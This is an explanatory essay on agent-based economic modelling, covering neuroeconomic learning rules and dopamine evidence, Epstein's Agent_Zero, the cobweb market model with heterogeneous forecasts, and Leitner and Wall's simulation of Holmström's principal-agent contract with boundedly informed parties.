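Several learning rules predict people's choices in experiments about equally well. Neuroeconomics, the study of what happens in the brain when people and animals make decisions about rewards, might help rule some of them out, because rules that lead to the same choices can require different computations. So far, agent-based modellers have gained more ideas than data from it.

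Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) shows which parts of a person's brain use more energy during a task, although each reading averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons. Electrodes can record single neurons, mostly in animals. Researchers also give people drugs that alter brain chemistry or study patients with brain injuries.

Chen (2014), in *Neuroeconomics and Agent-Based Computational Economics*, asks whether neuroeconomic evidence can guide the choice of a model for an agent, such as reinforcement learning, and of its parameters, such as its attitude to risk. Such evidence might also guide how an agent weights probabilities in prospect theory. An agent with Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters distorts probabilities in the same way in every situation. Jin and Frydman (2025), in *On the source and instability of probability weighting*, start from "efficient coding", the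 principle that the brain encodes more accurately what it expects to encounter often. If this applies to probabilities, the distortion should change with the probabilities a person expects to see. They varied those expectations in an experiment and found evidence consistent with this prediction. If they are right, an agent needs a rule for adjusting its weighting parameter to its surroundings.

### Reward prediction errors

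A reward prediction error is the difference between the reward an agent receives and the reward it expected. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner put such errors at the centre of a 1972 model of how animals learn that a signal predicts food. In its simplest form, an agent that expects a reward $V$ and receives $r$ revises its expectation to

$$V+\alpha(r-V)$$

where the learning rate $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1.

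Suppose the street vendor expects $10 a day at the station and has a learning rate of 0.2. If the vendor earns $20 one day, the error is +$10 and the expectation rises to $12. If the vendor earns only $5 the next day, the error is −$7 and the expectation falls to $10.60. Under Roth and Erev's rule, the same $5 day made the vendor slightly more likely to return.

Economists already had this equation. Sarin and Vahid's rule applies it to each action separately. Camerer and Ho's experience-weighted attraction also contains it. If attractions average past payoffs ($\kappa=0$), accumulated experience $\mathcal N$ levels off at $1/\alpha$, and the attraction of the chosen action then changes by exactly $\alpha(\pi_i-Q_i)$. Neuroscience could add a biological reason to prefer these rules to others.

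Rescorla and Wagner's model treats each trial as a single event, so it cannot represent when a reward is due. In the 1980s, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed a version that updates from moment to moment, called temporal-difference learning. The agent predicts the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less, and its error at time $t$ is

$$\delta(t)=r(t)+\gamma\hat V(t+1)-\hat V(t)$$

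Here $\hat V(t)$ is the predicted value of all rewards from time $t$ onwards, and $\gamma$ discounts later ones. An error can now occur before any reward arrives, because good news raises $\hat V(t+1)$.

In an invented example, a light comes on at an unpredictable moment and a drop of juice worth 1 follows one step later. With $\gamma=1$ and a learning rate of 0.5, the error gradually moves from the juice to the light:

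| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error when the juice is due | Prediction afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| After many trials | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Juice then withheld | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |

### The evidence from dopamine

Dopamine neurons in monkeys follow this pattern closely. These cells lie deep in the brain and release dopamine in areas involved in motivation and action. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) describes recordings from monkeys that learned to touch a lever for juice when a light came on. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst after the juice. After several days, they fired when the light came on and no longer reacted to the juice. If no juice came, their firing dropped below its normal rate just when the juice was due. Between 55% and 80%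 of the dopamine neurons responded in these ways.

Recordings alone cannot establish that dopamine causes learning. A better test uses "blocking". If a rat already knows that a light predicts food and an experimenter adds a sound, the rat learns nothing about the sound, because the food is no longer a surprise. In 2013, Steinberg and colleagues artificially activated rats' dopamine neurons in such a task, and the rats did learn about the added signal. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, call this experiment an "instant classic".

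They also think the field is probably in transition, and that researchers will either substantially improve the temporal-difference account or abandon it. Many dopamine neurons do not signal reward prediction errors. In three experiments with rats, *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* found that artificial dopamine bursts did not make the preceding signals valuable to the animals. The rats instead learned which events followed which, even when no reward was involved. This makes it harder to use dopamine to justify simple reinforcement learning in agents, because learning what follows what is closer to belief learning.

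Evidence from people is also mixed. *Computational psychopharmacology* describes an experiment by Pessiglione and colleagues in which volunteers chose between an option that paid off 75% of the time and one that paid off 25%. People who took L-dopa, which the body turns into dopamine, learned differently from people who took haloperidol, which blocks dopamine receptors. *Dopamine regulates decision thresholds in human reinforcement learning in males* reports a similar experiment with the same two drugs, but found no credible improvement in learning under L-dopa. Both drugs seemed instead to lower the amount of evidence the men needed before they chose.

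The most specific constraint on a learning rule comes from an experiment on mice in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026). Thirsty mice heard a short tone and then received sugar water, with about 60 seconds between trials for one group and about 600 for the other. The mice with short waits needed 94 trials on average before they began to lick in anticipation, and the mice with long waits needed about nine, so both groups took about the same total time to learn. The dopamine response to the tone also appeared after a tenth as many trials in the group with long waits.

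Standard rules treat $\alpha$ as a free parameter, whereas in these mice it was proportional to the time between rewards. If people learn this way, an agent that trades once a month should learn far more from each trade than one that trades every hour. Nobody has shown that the rule extends to human traders, but an economist could test it.

### Agents with different working memories

Wall and Leitner cite Chen and Wang's *Emergent Complexity in Agent-Based Computational Economics* (2011) for the idea that agent-based models can incorporate findings from neuroeconomics. Chen and Wang mainly complain that modellers had paid "almost no attention" to differences in intelligence. Modellers tended to make software agents as clever as possible, and usually equally clever. But differences in ability can affect how people behave in markets. Casari, Ham and Kagel ran auctions in which the object was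 worth the same to everyone but nobody knew its value. Bidders with below-median scores on American college admission tests kept overpaying on average, even after gaining experience.

Chen, Zeng and Yu, in *Co-Evolving Trading Strategies to Analyze Bounded Rationality in Double Auction Markets*, built what was probably the first agent-based model to address this. In the model, buyers and sellers both make offers, and each trader develops its strategies by genetic programming. The trader keeps a population of small programs, each a possible strategy, and repeatedly recombines the more successful ones. The size of this population represents the trader's "working memory capacity".

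Markets with higher-capacity traders were more efficient, meaning buyers and sellers together realised more of the possible gains from trade. Traders with a capacity of 50 quite often found complex, profitable strategies that traders with a capacity of 10 never found. Pairs of high-capacity traders also worked out ways to cooperate for mutual benefit, while low-capacity pairs did not.

Chen and Wang concede that the efficiency result may be crude. Construct validity is also a problem, because a population of 50 does not correspond to any particular person's test score, let alone to a measurement of the brain. The analogy is still reasonable, since psychologists often test working memory by how many tasks a person can handle at once, and a larger population lets a program process more strategies in parallel. In *Cognitive ability and earnings performance*, Tai, Chen and Yang (2018) had people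 with different working memory capacities trade against artificial traders, which bid truthfully in one treatment and adapted in the other. Modellers could eventually learn from experiments like this how capacity relates to trading behaviour, although the experiments measure capacity with psychological tests, not scanners.

Agents can also differ in how they learn. Chen and Wang found only one study, by Chan and colleagues in 1999, that mixed several learning methods in the same market. Traders who followed momentum and never learned did worst while prices were still adjusting. Chan and colleagues did not use data on people to choose the methods.

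### Emotion, deliberation and Agent_Zero

Many psychologists and neuroscientists divide decision-making between an affective system, which is quick, short-sighted and emotional, and a deliberative one, which looks ahead. Some brain studies support this division, though other studies suggest that a more unified set of processes evaluates options. Economists have used the two-system view in mathematical models of saving and risk-taking, but in 2011 Chen and Wang found that most software agents still had only one system.

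They suggested reinterpreting existing models. In a market with traders who follow trends and traders who look to fundamental value, for example, the trend-followers could represent the affective system and the others the deliberative one. This would change the labels but not the simulated prices. Chen and Chie did build a new model, in which consumers' preferences consist of separable modules, and found that a firm designing its products in modules outperformed one that did not. Ideas about the modular brain inspired the design of these consumers, but Chen and Chie used no brain data in it.

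The best-known agent with separate emotional and deliberative parts is Agent_Zero, the work of the modeller Joshua Epstein. Epstein, in *Agent_Zero* (2013), gives each agent three modules. The emotional module is easiest to think of as a level of fear, $v_i$, which follows Rescorla and Wagner's equation:

$$v_i(t+1)=v_i(t)+\alpha\,(\lambda-v_i(t))$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 when the agent experiences something frightening, such as an attack, and 0 when it does not. The deliberative module is a rough estimate of the danger, $p_i$, based on how common attacks have recently been nearby. The social module adds the fear and estimates of other agents, each multiplied by a weight $\omega_{ji}$ for agent $j$'s influence on agent $i$:

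$$D_i=v_i+p_i+\sum_{j\neq i}\omega_{ji}\,(v_j+p_j)$$

The agent acts when $D_i$ exceeds its threshold $\tau_i$. *Steady-state Analysis of a Neural-cognition Based Human-social Behavior Model* (2018) describes the same decision rule, in which an agent's own components and those of its neighbours count towards a threshold.

Suppose an agent has a threshold of 0.5 and has never seen an attack, so its own fear and estimate are both zero. It has two companions. Each companion's fear and estimate add up to 1, and this sum counts toward the agent's total with a weight of 0.3. The agent's total is 0.6, so it acts. It can even act before its companions do. If they have the same threshold, pay no attention to anyone else and are at only 0.4 each, neither of them acts. But with weights of 0.7, they bring the agent's total to 0.56, so it acts.

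Epstein presents the simulations as parables. In the best known, three soldiers occupy a territory. Two patrol an area where attacks occur, become fearful and start destroying everything around them. The third stays in a quiet corner and never experiences an attack, but joins in the destruction because of the other two. In another run, this soldier acts before the others, and Epstein suggests that an apparent leader may simply be the person most susceptible to other people's feelings. These runs are not evidence that real soldiers or mobs behave this way for these reasons.

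In the model, other agents' fear adds to the pressure on an agent to act but never changes that agent's own fear. *On the modeling of neural cognition for social network applications* (2017) identifies this as a drawback and generalises the model to remove it. *AgentZero++* (2025) implements eight of the fourteen extensions that Epstein proposed, including ones that let agents avoid danger and strengthen their ties with emotionally similar agents. Like the original parables, it is mainly about conflict.

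However, Epstein's ambitions include economics. In *Agent Zero Integrative Economics*, Epstein calls Agent_Zero a "cognitively plausible alternative to the rational actor", and in *Inverse Generative Social Science* proposes using it as a starting point from which computers could evolve other alternatives. The modules draw on neuroscience for their general form, but the fear equation came from research on animal behaviour, and Epstein did not estimate its parameters from brain data.

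### Do economists need data from the brain?

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008) that brain scans cannot refute an economic model, because the model makes claims about what people choose and not about the brain. In their view, "utility" summarises consistent choices, and using it does not imply that the brain calculates anything. If a finding about the brain implies something about choices, economists can test that implication with choice data. For instance, to learn whether sadness changes what people will pay for something, a researcher can make some of them sad and record what they pay.

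Defenders of neuroeconomics mostly accept this in principle but reply that it fails in practice, since nobody can run every possible experiment on choice. Evidence about the brain can suggest which experiments are worth running. For example, someone might buy a sale item out of temptation or to avoid regretting a missed bargain. The purchase is the same, but if the two motives involve different brain processes, a researcher has a reason to look for situations where they lead to different choices.

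Other critics doubt that measurements from a few dozen people in a scanner can explain a market with millions. Chen and Wang see agent-based models as the answer, because a modeller can give a bias to thousands of agents and see whether it affects the aggregate outcome. The markets with randomly bidding traders suggest that sometimes it may not.

Gul and Pesendorfer's argument is weaker against agent-based models than against the models they had in mind. It protects theories that make no claims about mental processes, but a modeller who defends a learning rule as realistic makes such a claim, and evidence from the brain could contradict it. A modeller who only needs agents to make the right choices can still do without that evidence. In practice, choice data have provided most of the evidence. Camerer and Ho estimated their rule from choices alone, and the licking of Burke's mice would have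 shown the effect of longer waits without any dopamine measurements.

Few, if any, economic simulations appear to take their rules or parameters directly from brain measurements, though nobody seems to have published a count. Chen and Wang describe none in their survey. Ten years later, Steinbacher and colleagues listed sources of data for agent-based models, including surveys, social media, phone calls, wearable sensors and censuses, but no brain data. As an example of the cognitively plausible agents that Epstein calls for, they cite a model by Sircova and colleagues, who used personality surveys and focus groups to set how much agents cooperate.

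There also seems to be no published case in which neural data improved an economic simulation's predictions. A researcher could test for such an improvement by fitting the same agents once to people's choices alone and once to their choices and brain measurements, then comparing how well the two versions predict the behaviour of new people in a new market.

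## Why do relaxed assumptions cost the closed-form solution?

Prospect theory, Roth-Erev learning and reward prediction errors are all short formulas, so it is easy to calculate what one agent who follows them will do next. But when many agents follow such rules and affect each other, there may be no formula for aggregate outcomes such as the price or the unemployment rate.

The reasons are easiest to see in one small market whose assumptions a theorist relaxes gradually. Growers of a perishable crop decide how much to plant one season before they sell it, so they have to forecast the price. Muth (1961), in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, used a market like this to introduce the idea of rational expectations. If the price in season $t$ is $p_t$ and growers expected it to be $p^e_t$, then

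$$\text{demand}=a-b\,p_t,\qquad \text{supply}=c+d\,p^e_t$$

and the price settles where the two are equal. The parameters $b$ and $d$ measure how strongly buyers respond to the price and growers to the expected price. In the example below, $a=12$, $b=2$, $c=0$ and $d=1$, with prices in dollars.

### Growers with perfect foresight

If growers always forecast correctly, $p^e_t$ equals $p_t$, and setting demand equal to supply gives

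$$p^*=\frac{a-c}{b+d}$$

This closed-form solution gives $4 in the example, or $5 if buyers want three more units at every price.

The formula is this simple partly because the growers' supplies are easy to add up, or aggregate. If each grower's supply curve is a straight line and all growers expect the same price, total supply is also a straight line, however much the farms differ in size. If the individual curves bent and growers expected different prices, total supply would depend on which growers expected which prices.

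The other simplification is perfect foresight, the assumption that growers forecast the price correctly. If they forecast $6, they bring six units to market, which sell for only $3 each. If they forecast $3, the price is $4.50. Only a forecast of $4 comes true. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point, and perfect foresight lets the theorist solve for it directly without explaining how growers would find it.

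Muth's version adds random changes in supply, such as from the weather, so growers cannot foresee the price exactly. Their forecast equals the model's prediction of the average price. If good and bad harvests average out, they still expect $4, and each unexpected extra unit lowers the actual price by 50 cents. Muth argued that if growers' forecasts were substantially worse than the theory's, somebody could make money by speculating or by selling better forecasts. He did not claim that growers solve equations.

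### Growers who expect last season's price

Suppose growers simply expect last season's price to continue. The price is then

$$p_t=\frac{a-c-d\,p_{t-1}}{b}$$

From a starting price of $6, it goes to $3, $4.50 and $3.75, and gradually settles at $4. Subtracting $p^*$ from both sides shows why:

$$p_t-p^*=-\frac{d}{b}\,(p_{t-1}-p^*)$$

The gap between the price and its equilibrium value changes sign each season and, with $d/b=\tfrac12$, halves.

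If growers respond more strongly, with $d=3$, the equilibrium price is $2.40 and the gap grows by half each season. A starting price of $3 leads to $1.50, $3.75, $0.38 and $5.44. The next price would be negative, so the straight-line demand curve no longer makes sense. From a starting price of $6, the price would become negative after one season.

These growers are much less rational, but the model still has a closed-form solution. After $t$ seasons the price is $p^*+(-d/b)^t(p_0-p^*)$, where $p_0$ is the starting price. The theorist can no longer solve directly for a self-confirming forecast and has to follow the market season by season. This still takes only one line of algebra, because the equation is linear and only the last price carries over from one season to the next.

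Economists also objected that the model's naive growers overestimate the price one season, underestimate it the next, and never notice the pattern. Muth pointed out that real cycles in hog prices lasted too long to fit the theory.

### Growers who choose between forecasts

Brock and Hommes (1997), in *A Rational Route to Randomness*, let growers respond to their mistakes. Each season, a grower either pays $C$ for a perfect forecast or uses last season's price for free. If a share $n_{t-1}$ of growers have bought the forecast for season $t$, demand equals supply when

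$$a-b\,p_t=c+d\,\big[n_{t-1}\,p_t+(1-n_{t-1})\,p_{t-1}\big]$$

and solving for the price gives

$$p_t=\frac{a-c-(1-n_{t-1})\,d\,p_{t-1}}{b+n_{t-1}\,d}$$

If everyone buys the forecast, this is the perfect-foresight formula. If nobody does, it is the naive one.

After each sale, growers compare the two methods. *Heterogeneous Agent Models* (Hommes, 2005) shows that the perfect forecast, before its cost is deducted, earns a grower $\tfrac{d}{2}(p_t-p_{t-1})^2$ more than the free one. The new share $n_t$ comes from the logit formula that Anufriev and Hommes later applied to forecasting rules. In this formula, a higher $\beta$ means that growers respond more strongly to differences in profit.

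The model is no longer linear, because the share of growers multiplies the price and itself depends on the square of the last price change. The current price and share determine next season's price. But substituting one season's equation into the next produces an ever longer expression that does not simplify, and there is no known general formula for the price after $t$ seasons.

A theorist can still find out whether the market returns to equilibrium after a small disturbance. At the equilibrium price both forecasts are the same, so paying for one is a waste of money, and the logit formula gives the share who do so anyway as $n^*=1/(1+e^{\beta C})$. Near equilibrium, price changes are small and their squares are tiny, so this share barely moves. Treating it as constant gives

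$$p_t-p^*\approx-\frac{(1-n^*)\,d}{b+n^*d}\,(p_{t-1}-p^*)$$

This has the same form as the equation for naive growers, and the gap shrinks if the fraction is below 1. With $b=2$ and $d=3$, that requires more than a sixth of growers to buy the forecast. Putting in the formula for $n^*$ turns this into a condition on $\beta$, which applies when $d$ is greater than $b$:

$$\beta<\frac{1}{C}\ln\frac{d+b}{d-b}$$

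If the forecast costs $1, the market is stable for $\beta$ below about 1.61. The same market exploded when all growers were naive.

Above the threshold, small disturbances grow. At $\beta=3$ the price ends up alternating between about $2.12 and $2.68, and at higher values it can become irregular. Here is what happens at $\beta=10$ if the price starts at $2.60 and nobody has bought the forecast:

| Season | Price | Share who buy the forecast for the next season |
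|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2.60 | 0% |
| 1 | $2.10 | 0.2% |
| 2 | $2.85 | 17% |
| 3 | $1.95 | 88% |
| 4 | $2.43 | 0.1% |
| 5 | $2.35 | Under 0.1% |
| 6 to 9 | $2.47, $2.29, $2.57, $2.15 | Under 0.1% |
| 10 | $2.78 | 2% |
| 11 | $1.86 | 93% |
| 12 | $2.42 | 0.5% |

While the price is near $2.40, the free forecast is almost as good as the perfect one, so nearly everyone uses it. That makes the price swing more and more widely, until the free forecast's errors cost growers more than the perfect forecast would. Most growers then buy the perfect forecast, the price returns almost to equilibrium, and they stop buying it. The second round takes longer than the first because it starts closer to equilibrium.

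Small differences in the starting price can have large effects. If the starting price is $2.61 instead of $2.60, the price in season 7 is $1.89 instead of $2.29. Brock and Hommes proved that a high $\beta$ can lead to chaos if naive growers alone would destabilise the market and the forecast is costly. In chaos, tiny differences in starting conditions eventually produce quite different paths.

Growers who respond more sharply to profit can make the market less stable, but the irregularity disappears when $\beta$ is infinite. All growers then always pick the more profitable method, and eventually they all buy the forecast in the same season. This brings the price exactly to its equilibrium value, where it stays. According to Hommes, even a small random shock each season is enough to restart the swings.

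Some further additions still allow mathematical analysis. In *Local convergence properties of a cobweb model with rationally heterogeneous expectations*, Branch (2002) gave growers a third option, adaptive expectations, and could still derive the conditions for stability near equilibrium. The extra option can stabilise a market that would be unstable without it. But if growers judge forecasts by their profits over several past seasons instead of one, the model has more state variables, the quantities needed today to work out what happens next. Hommes notes that this version is harder to analyse. He relies on simulations, which suggest that it behaves similarly.

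### Growers who learn from their neighbours

Brock and Hommes track shares of growers rather than individual growers. Their related model of asset prices has a continuum of traders, who come in only two to four types, so Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona do not count it as agent-based.

Suppose instead that the market has 1,000 separate growers around the shore of a lake. They have farms of different sizes, each sees only the profits of the two growers next door, and each sometimes copies the more successful one, with some randomness. Demand still equals supply when

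$$a-b\,p_t=\sum_{i=1}^{1000}\big(c_i+d_i\,p^e_{i,t}\big)$$

so this season's price is as easy to calculate as before. Predicting later prices is much harder.

If half the growers buy the forecast and they all live along one stretch of the shore, only four growers have a neighbour who uses the other method, two at each end of the stretch. If buyers and non-buyers alternate, all 1,000 do. Far more growers could then switch next season, even if the farms were identical and this season's price were the same in both cases. The share of buyers is therefore no longer enough to predict what happens next.

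A theorist would need to know which growers use which method, and there are $2^{1000}$ possible arrangements, or about $10^{301}$. Because copying is random, an exact solution would have to give the probability of every arrangement in every season. A theorist could in principle write down equations for these probabilities, but nobody could solve them or even store them in full, so in practice the researcher has to simulate the market. Axtell (2000) argues in *Why Agents?* that for some important classes of problems, writing down equations "is not a useful activity".

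The main obstacles to a closed-form solution here are that growers differ in lasting ways and that it matters who lives next to whom. Large numbers and randomness are lesser problems. If the farms were identical and each grower compared notes with a stranger picked at random, chance differences would largely average out in a large population, and the current share of buyers would again be nearly enough to predict the next. Local interaction does not always prevent a mathematical solution, and some economists design behavioural models specifically to keep them solvable.

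### No formula, no proof, no understanding

When economists call a model intractable, they may mean any of three separate problems: there is no formula for its solution, nobody can prove anything general about it, or nobody understands why it behaves as it does.

Brock and Hommes's market has no general formula for the price path, but theorists have proved a good deal about it, including results that no number of simulation runs could establish. Hommes shows that if buyers respond to prices more strongly than growers do, the price reaches equilibrium from any starting point, whatever the values of $\beta$ and $C$. The same is true if the forecast is free.

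According to Axtell, the one significant disadvantage of agent-based models compared with mathematics is that a single run does not show how far the assumptions could change before the result disappeared. The condition on $\beta$ above gives that limit exactly for small disturbances. In the market around the lake, a researcher would have to vary the parameters and rerun the program each time. With ten values for each parameter, four parameters give 10,000 combinations and ten parameters give ten billion. In 2000, Axtell expected faster computers to make this manageable. They have helped, but each extra parameter still multiplies the work by ten.

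A model can be understandable even where proofs are missing. Hommes relies on simulations when growers remember several seasons of profits, but prices probably still swing because growers stop paying for good forecasts when prices are calm, which makes prices unstable again. A researcher could test this by making good forecasts free and checking whether the swings stop.

Conversely, a formula can leave out what a researcher most wants to understand. The perfect-foresight price is $(a-c)/(b+d)$ whether $d$ is 1 or 3, and this expression doesn't show that naive growers would approach the equilibrium in one case and move away from it in the other.

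Wall and Leitner's concern about internal validity is mainly about whether we can understand why a model behaves as it does. The market around the lake is more worrying than Brock and Hommes's partly because it has neither a formula nor general proofs. Several of its features could also produce the same swings, including the cost of the forecast, the way growers copy each other and the positions of the larger farms.

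### Equilibrium models without formulas

Many standard macroeconomic models have no closed-form solution either. *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* (Moll, 2024) discusses models in which households differ in wealth and income. Wages and interest rates in these models depend on how wealth is distributed, because richer and poorer households work and save differently. Two economies with the same interest rate today can have different rates next year if their wealth is distributed differently, much as two arrangements of growers around the lake can lead to different prices.

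Rational expectations make this worse. A household considering a mortgage must forecast interest rates, and to do so rationally it must forecast the wealth distribution of the whole economy. The distribution therefore becomes a state variable in every household's decision. A computer can approximate it with a list of perhaps 100,000 numbers, but the resulting problem is so hard that mathematicians have nicknamed its central equation the "Monster equation".

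Economists usually simplify the problem, most often by assuming that the economy stays close to its normal state, as in the analysis of small disturbances in the crop market. Methods that assume this are unsuitable for studying financial crises. In another approach, by Per Krusell and Anthony Smith, households forecast prices from a few summary numbers, such as average wealth. Both approaches solve the model for one set of parameter values at a time, so in this respect they have no advantage over an ABM.

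The equilibrium conditions still give economists several things that an ABM usually lacks, including a way to check the answer. Suppose a program reports that the perfect-foresight price in the first crop market is $4.10. If buyers want 3.8 units at that price and growers supply 4.1, the price must be wrong, and economists can tell this without knowing the right one. They can check a numerical solution of a large model in the same way, by measuring how far supply is from demand and how much households could gain by choosing differently. The average price in a simulated market is whatever the rules produced, so a programming error may go unnoticed if the number looks plausible.

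Equilibrium conditions also leave the modeller fewer choices to make. Under rational expectations, the model determines what people expect, so the modeller does not have to choose a forecasting rule or estimate its parameters. When a policy changes, the model shows how people would adjust, because they maximise again under the new policy. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona count this among the strengths of equilibrium models, though they add that the predictions may miss sudden crises and other effects of real behaviour. An agent with a fixed rule of thumb will keep using it after the policy changes unless the modeller has written a rule for abandoning it.

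These conditions can also help explain a model's results. If a tax cut raises investment in an equilibrium model, the economist can look for the cause in the incentives, prices and expectations that the conditions connect. This narrows the search, but in a large model several of these change at once, and the economist cannot tell from the numerical output alone which mattered most.

Rational expectations originally became popular partly because they made models easier to compute. In models with many different households, they make computation harder, and Moll proposes dropping them. Calculating how the wealth distribution changes from one year to the next is fairly easy. The models are extremely hard to solve only because households have to forecast that distribution. If households forecast wages and interest rates directly, for instance from recent values, each household's problem involves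 only a few numbers. A more realistic assumption would then make the model easier to solve, although Moll admits that this is speculative until someone finds a good replacement for rational expectations.

Some realistic assumptions would not help. In the standard version of "diagnostic expectations", for example, people overreact to recent news. The modeller represents this by distorting the rational forecast, so the computer has to find that forecast first.

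Moll wants to keep the assumptions that people make the best choices given their beliefs and that markets clear. ABMs typically drop both, along with rational expectations. Dropping only rational expectations might make a large model easier to solve and leave most of the checks in place, but a modeller who drops all three assumptions has to find other ways to check the results and trace their causes.

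## What happens when a solved contract model is given less capable parties?

Agentization, Guerrero and Axtell's procedure for relaxing a solved model's assumptions step by step, lets researchers compare the more realistic model's results with the original solution. Reinwald, Leitner and Wall (2021) use agentization in *Limited intelligence and performance-based compensation* to test how well a model's results hold when the people in it are more realistic.

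Leitner and Wall applied agentization to a contract model that the economist Bengt Holmström published in 1979. They gave the two parties less information than Holmström did and had them look for a good contract by trial and error.

### Holmström's hidden-action problem

In Holmström's model, a principal, such as an employer or a homeowner hiring a builder, pays a worker to carry out a task but cannot see how hard they work. Economists call the worker the "agent", but this section uses "worker" because both parties are agents in a simulation.

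The worker chooses an effort $a$. This effort and a random shock $\theta$, such as a competitor's price cut, determine the output $x$. The principal sees only the output, so the contract is a sharing rule $s(x)$, which sets the worker's pay for every possible output. The principal's utility is the remainder, $x-s(x)$. The worker's utility is $V(s(x))-G(a)$, where $V$ is the value of the pay to the worker and $G$ is the disutility of the effort. The worker dislikes risk and the principal is indifferent to it.

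The principal's problem is to find

$$\max_{s,\,a}\;E[x-s(x)]$$

subject to two constraints:

$$E[V(s(x))-G(a)]\ge \underline{U},\qquad a\in\arg\max_{a'}E[V(s(x))-G(a')]$$

The participation constraint, on the left, requires the contract to be worth at least $\underline U$, the value of the worker's best alternative, since the worker would otherwise turn it down. The incentive compatibility constraint, on the right, requires the effort the principal intends to be what the worker would choose.

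The optimal sharing rule satisfies

$$\frac{1}{V'(s(x))}=\lambda+\mu\,\frac{f_a(x,a)}{f(x,a)}$$

Here $V'$ is the value to the worker of one more dollar, $f(x,a)$ is the probability density of output $x$ when effort is $a$, and $f_a$ is how much that density changes as effort rises. The last fraction is positive for outputs that become more likely when the worker tries harder. $\lambda$ and $\mu$ measure how much each constraint reduces the principal's payoff. If the principal could observe effort, $\mu$ would be zero and the worker would get a fixed wage, leaving all the risk with the principal. Because effort is hidden, $\mu$ is positive, and the worker earns more for outputs that are more likely under greater effort.

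To find this rule, the principal has to know how likely each shock is, which efforts are possible, how effort becomes output, and what the worker wants. A principal who knows all this can offer the best contract immediately.

### What the simulation changes

Leitner and Wall removed two pieces of this knowledge and kept the rest.

| Information | Holmström's model | The simulation |
|---|---|---|
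| How likely each shock is | Both know | Neither knows; each averages the shocks it remembers |
| Which efforts are possible | Both know | The worker knows; the principal discovers a few at a time |
| How effort and shocks produce output | Both know | Both know |
| The worker's preferences and alternatives | Both know | Both know |
| The actual effort and shock | Only the worker knows | Only the worker knows; the principal estimates the shock |

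A computer also needs specific functions where Holmström had general ones. In the simulation, output is $x=50a+\theta$ and the worker receives a share $\phi$ of it. The worker's utility is

$$\frac{1-e^{-0.5\,\phi x}}{0.5}-0.1a^2$$

The fixed share also departs from Holmström's model. With this utility function and normally distributed shocks, his formula makes pay follow a logarithmic curve, not a straight line. Leitner and Wall therefore solved the problem again for a fully informed principal who can offer only a share of output, and used that solution as their benchmark.

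In the benchmark, with the shock set to its average of zero, the best share is about 2%, which leads the worker to choose an effort of about 1.92 and produce about 96 units. Halving the share to 1% lowers effort to 1.65. Doubling it to 4% also lowers effort, to 1.75, because the worker values each extra dollar less as pay rises.

The simulated worker also acts as if the average of the shocks it remembers were certain to happen, whereas Holmström's worker considers every possible shock and its probability.

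### One simulated period

In an invented example, the principal expects no shock and wants an effort of 1.6, which would produce 80 units. The principal offers the share that should lead the worker to choose this effort.

The worker's remembered shocks average −20, so the worker expects bad luck and therefore low pay. This makes each extra dollar worth more to the worker, who chooses an effort of about 1.7. The worker accepts the contract because it looks better than the alternative.

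The shock turns out to be +10, and the output is 95. The worker sees the shock and remembers it. The principal sees only the output, assumes the effort was 1.6, and concludes the shock was +15. The principal remembers this wrong figure, which affects later forecasts.

The principal then looks for a better target by comparing the current one, 1.6, with two other efforts that the program draws at random. It keeps whichever of the three it expects to be best. The program sometimes draws from a band around the current target, which is a local search, and sometimes from the rest of the range the principal believes possible, which is a global search. Wall and Leitner compare this method, called hill-climbing, to a hiker who cannot see the whole landscape and only moves to higher ground.

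The range of effort the principal believes possible depends on the latest forecast of the shock. If a new forecast puts the current target outside that range, the principal starts again from a random effort inside it.

### How close the principal gets

Leitner and Wall varied four parameters. Both parties remembered one shock, three shocks or all of them. The band for local searches covered a tenth, a fifth or a third of the range. The principal's tendency to search globally was 25%, 50% or 75%. The standard deviation of the shocks was 5%, 25%, 45% or 65% of the optimal output. They ran each of the 108 resulting scenarios 700 times, with 20 periods per run.

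The following table gives the results for the calmest and most turbulent settings. Each range covers the nine combinations of search settings.

| Shocks remembered | Size of shocks | Average final effort, relative to optimum | Efforts above the optimum | Average excess in those cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 73–84% | 1–5% | 1–2% |
| One | 65% | 68–72% | 19–22% | 29–32% |
| Three | 5% | 89–92% | 3–5% | Under 1% |
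| Three | 65% | 77–81% | 16–23% | 13–14% |
| All | 5% | 95–97% | 3–8% | Under 1% |
| All | 65% | 88–91% | 18–21% | 7–8% |

Average effort did not reach the optimum in any of the 108 scenarios. Leitner and Wall attribute this to what they call the Sisyphus effect, after the figure in Greek myth who must push a boulder up a hill forever. The best target lies close to the upper limit of what the principal can get the worker to do. As the principal approaches that target, even a small change in the forecast can move the limit below the current target, and the search starts again.

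Too little time does not fully explain the shortfall. When shocks were at least 25% of the optimal output, average effort levelled off after about five periods. But in the calmest setting, some principals with short memories were still improving slowly at the end. Those who searched locally within a tenth of the range reached 73–74% of the optimum, compared with 82–84% for those who used a wider band. Leitner and Wall argue that a wider band tends to leave the principal further from the limit, so fewer changes in the forecast force a restart.

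The other main finding is that workers sometimes try harder than they would under the optimal contract. Because of this "excess effort", effort varies in ways the averages don't show. With one remembered shock and the largest shocks, about a fifth of efforts are roughly 30% above the optimum. For the average to be about 70% of the optimum, the remaining efforts must average only about 55%.

The simulated workers are entirely selfish and put in excess effort only because they have misjudged the conditions. Leitner and Wall point out that an employer might mistake this effort for gratitude. Economists have long suggested that workers repay generous wages by working harder than they must.

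### Tracing the causes

The solved model makes it possible to say more about why these things happen. Suppose both parties expect a shock of $\hat\theta$. It follows from the worker's utility function that the highest effort any share can bring about, $\bar a$, satisfies

$$\bar a\left(\bar a+\frac{\hat\theta}{50}\right)=\frac{10}{e}\approx 3.68$$

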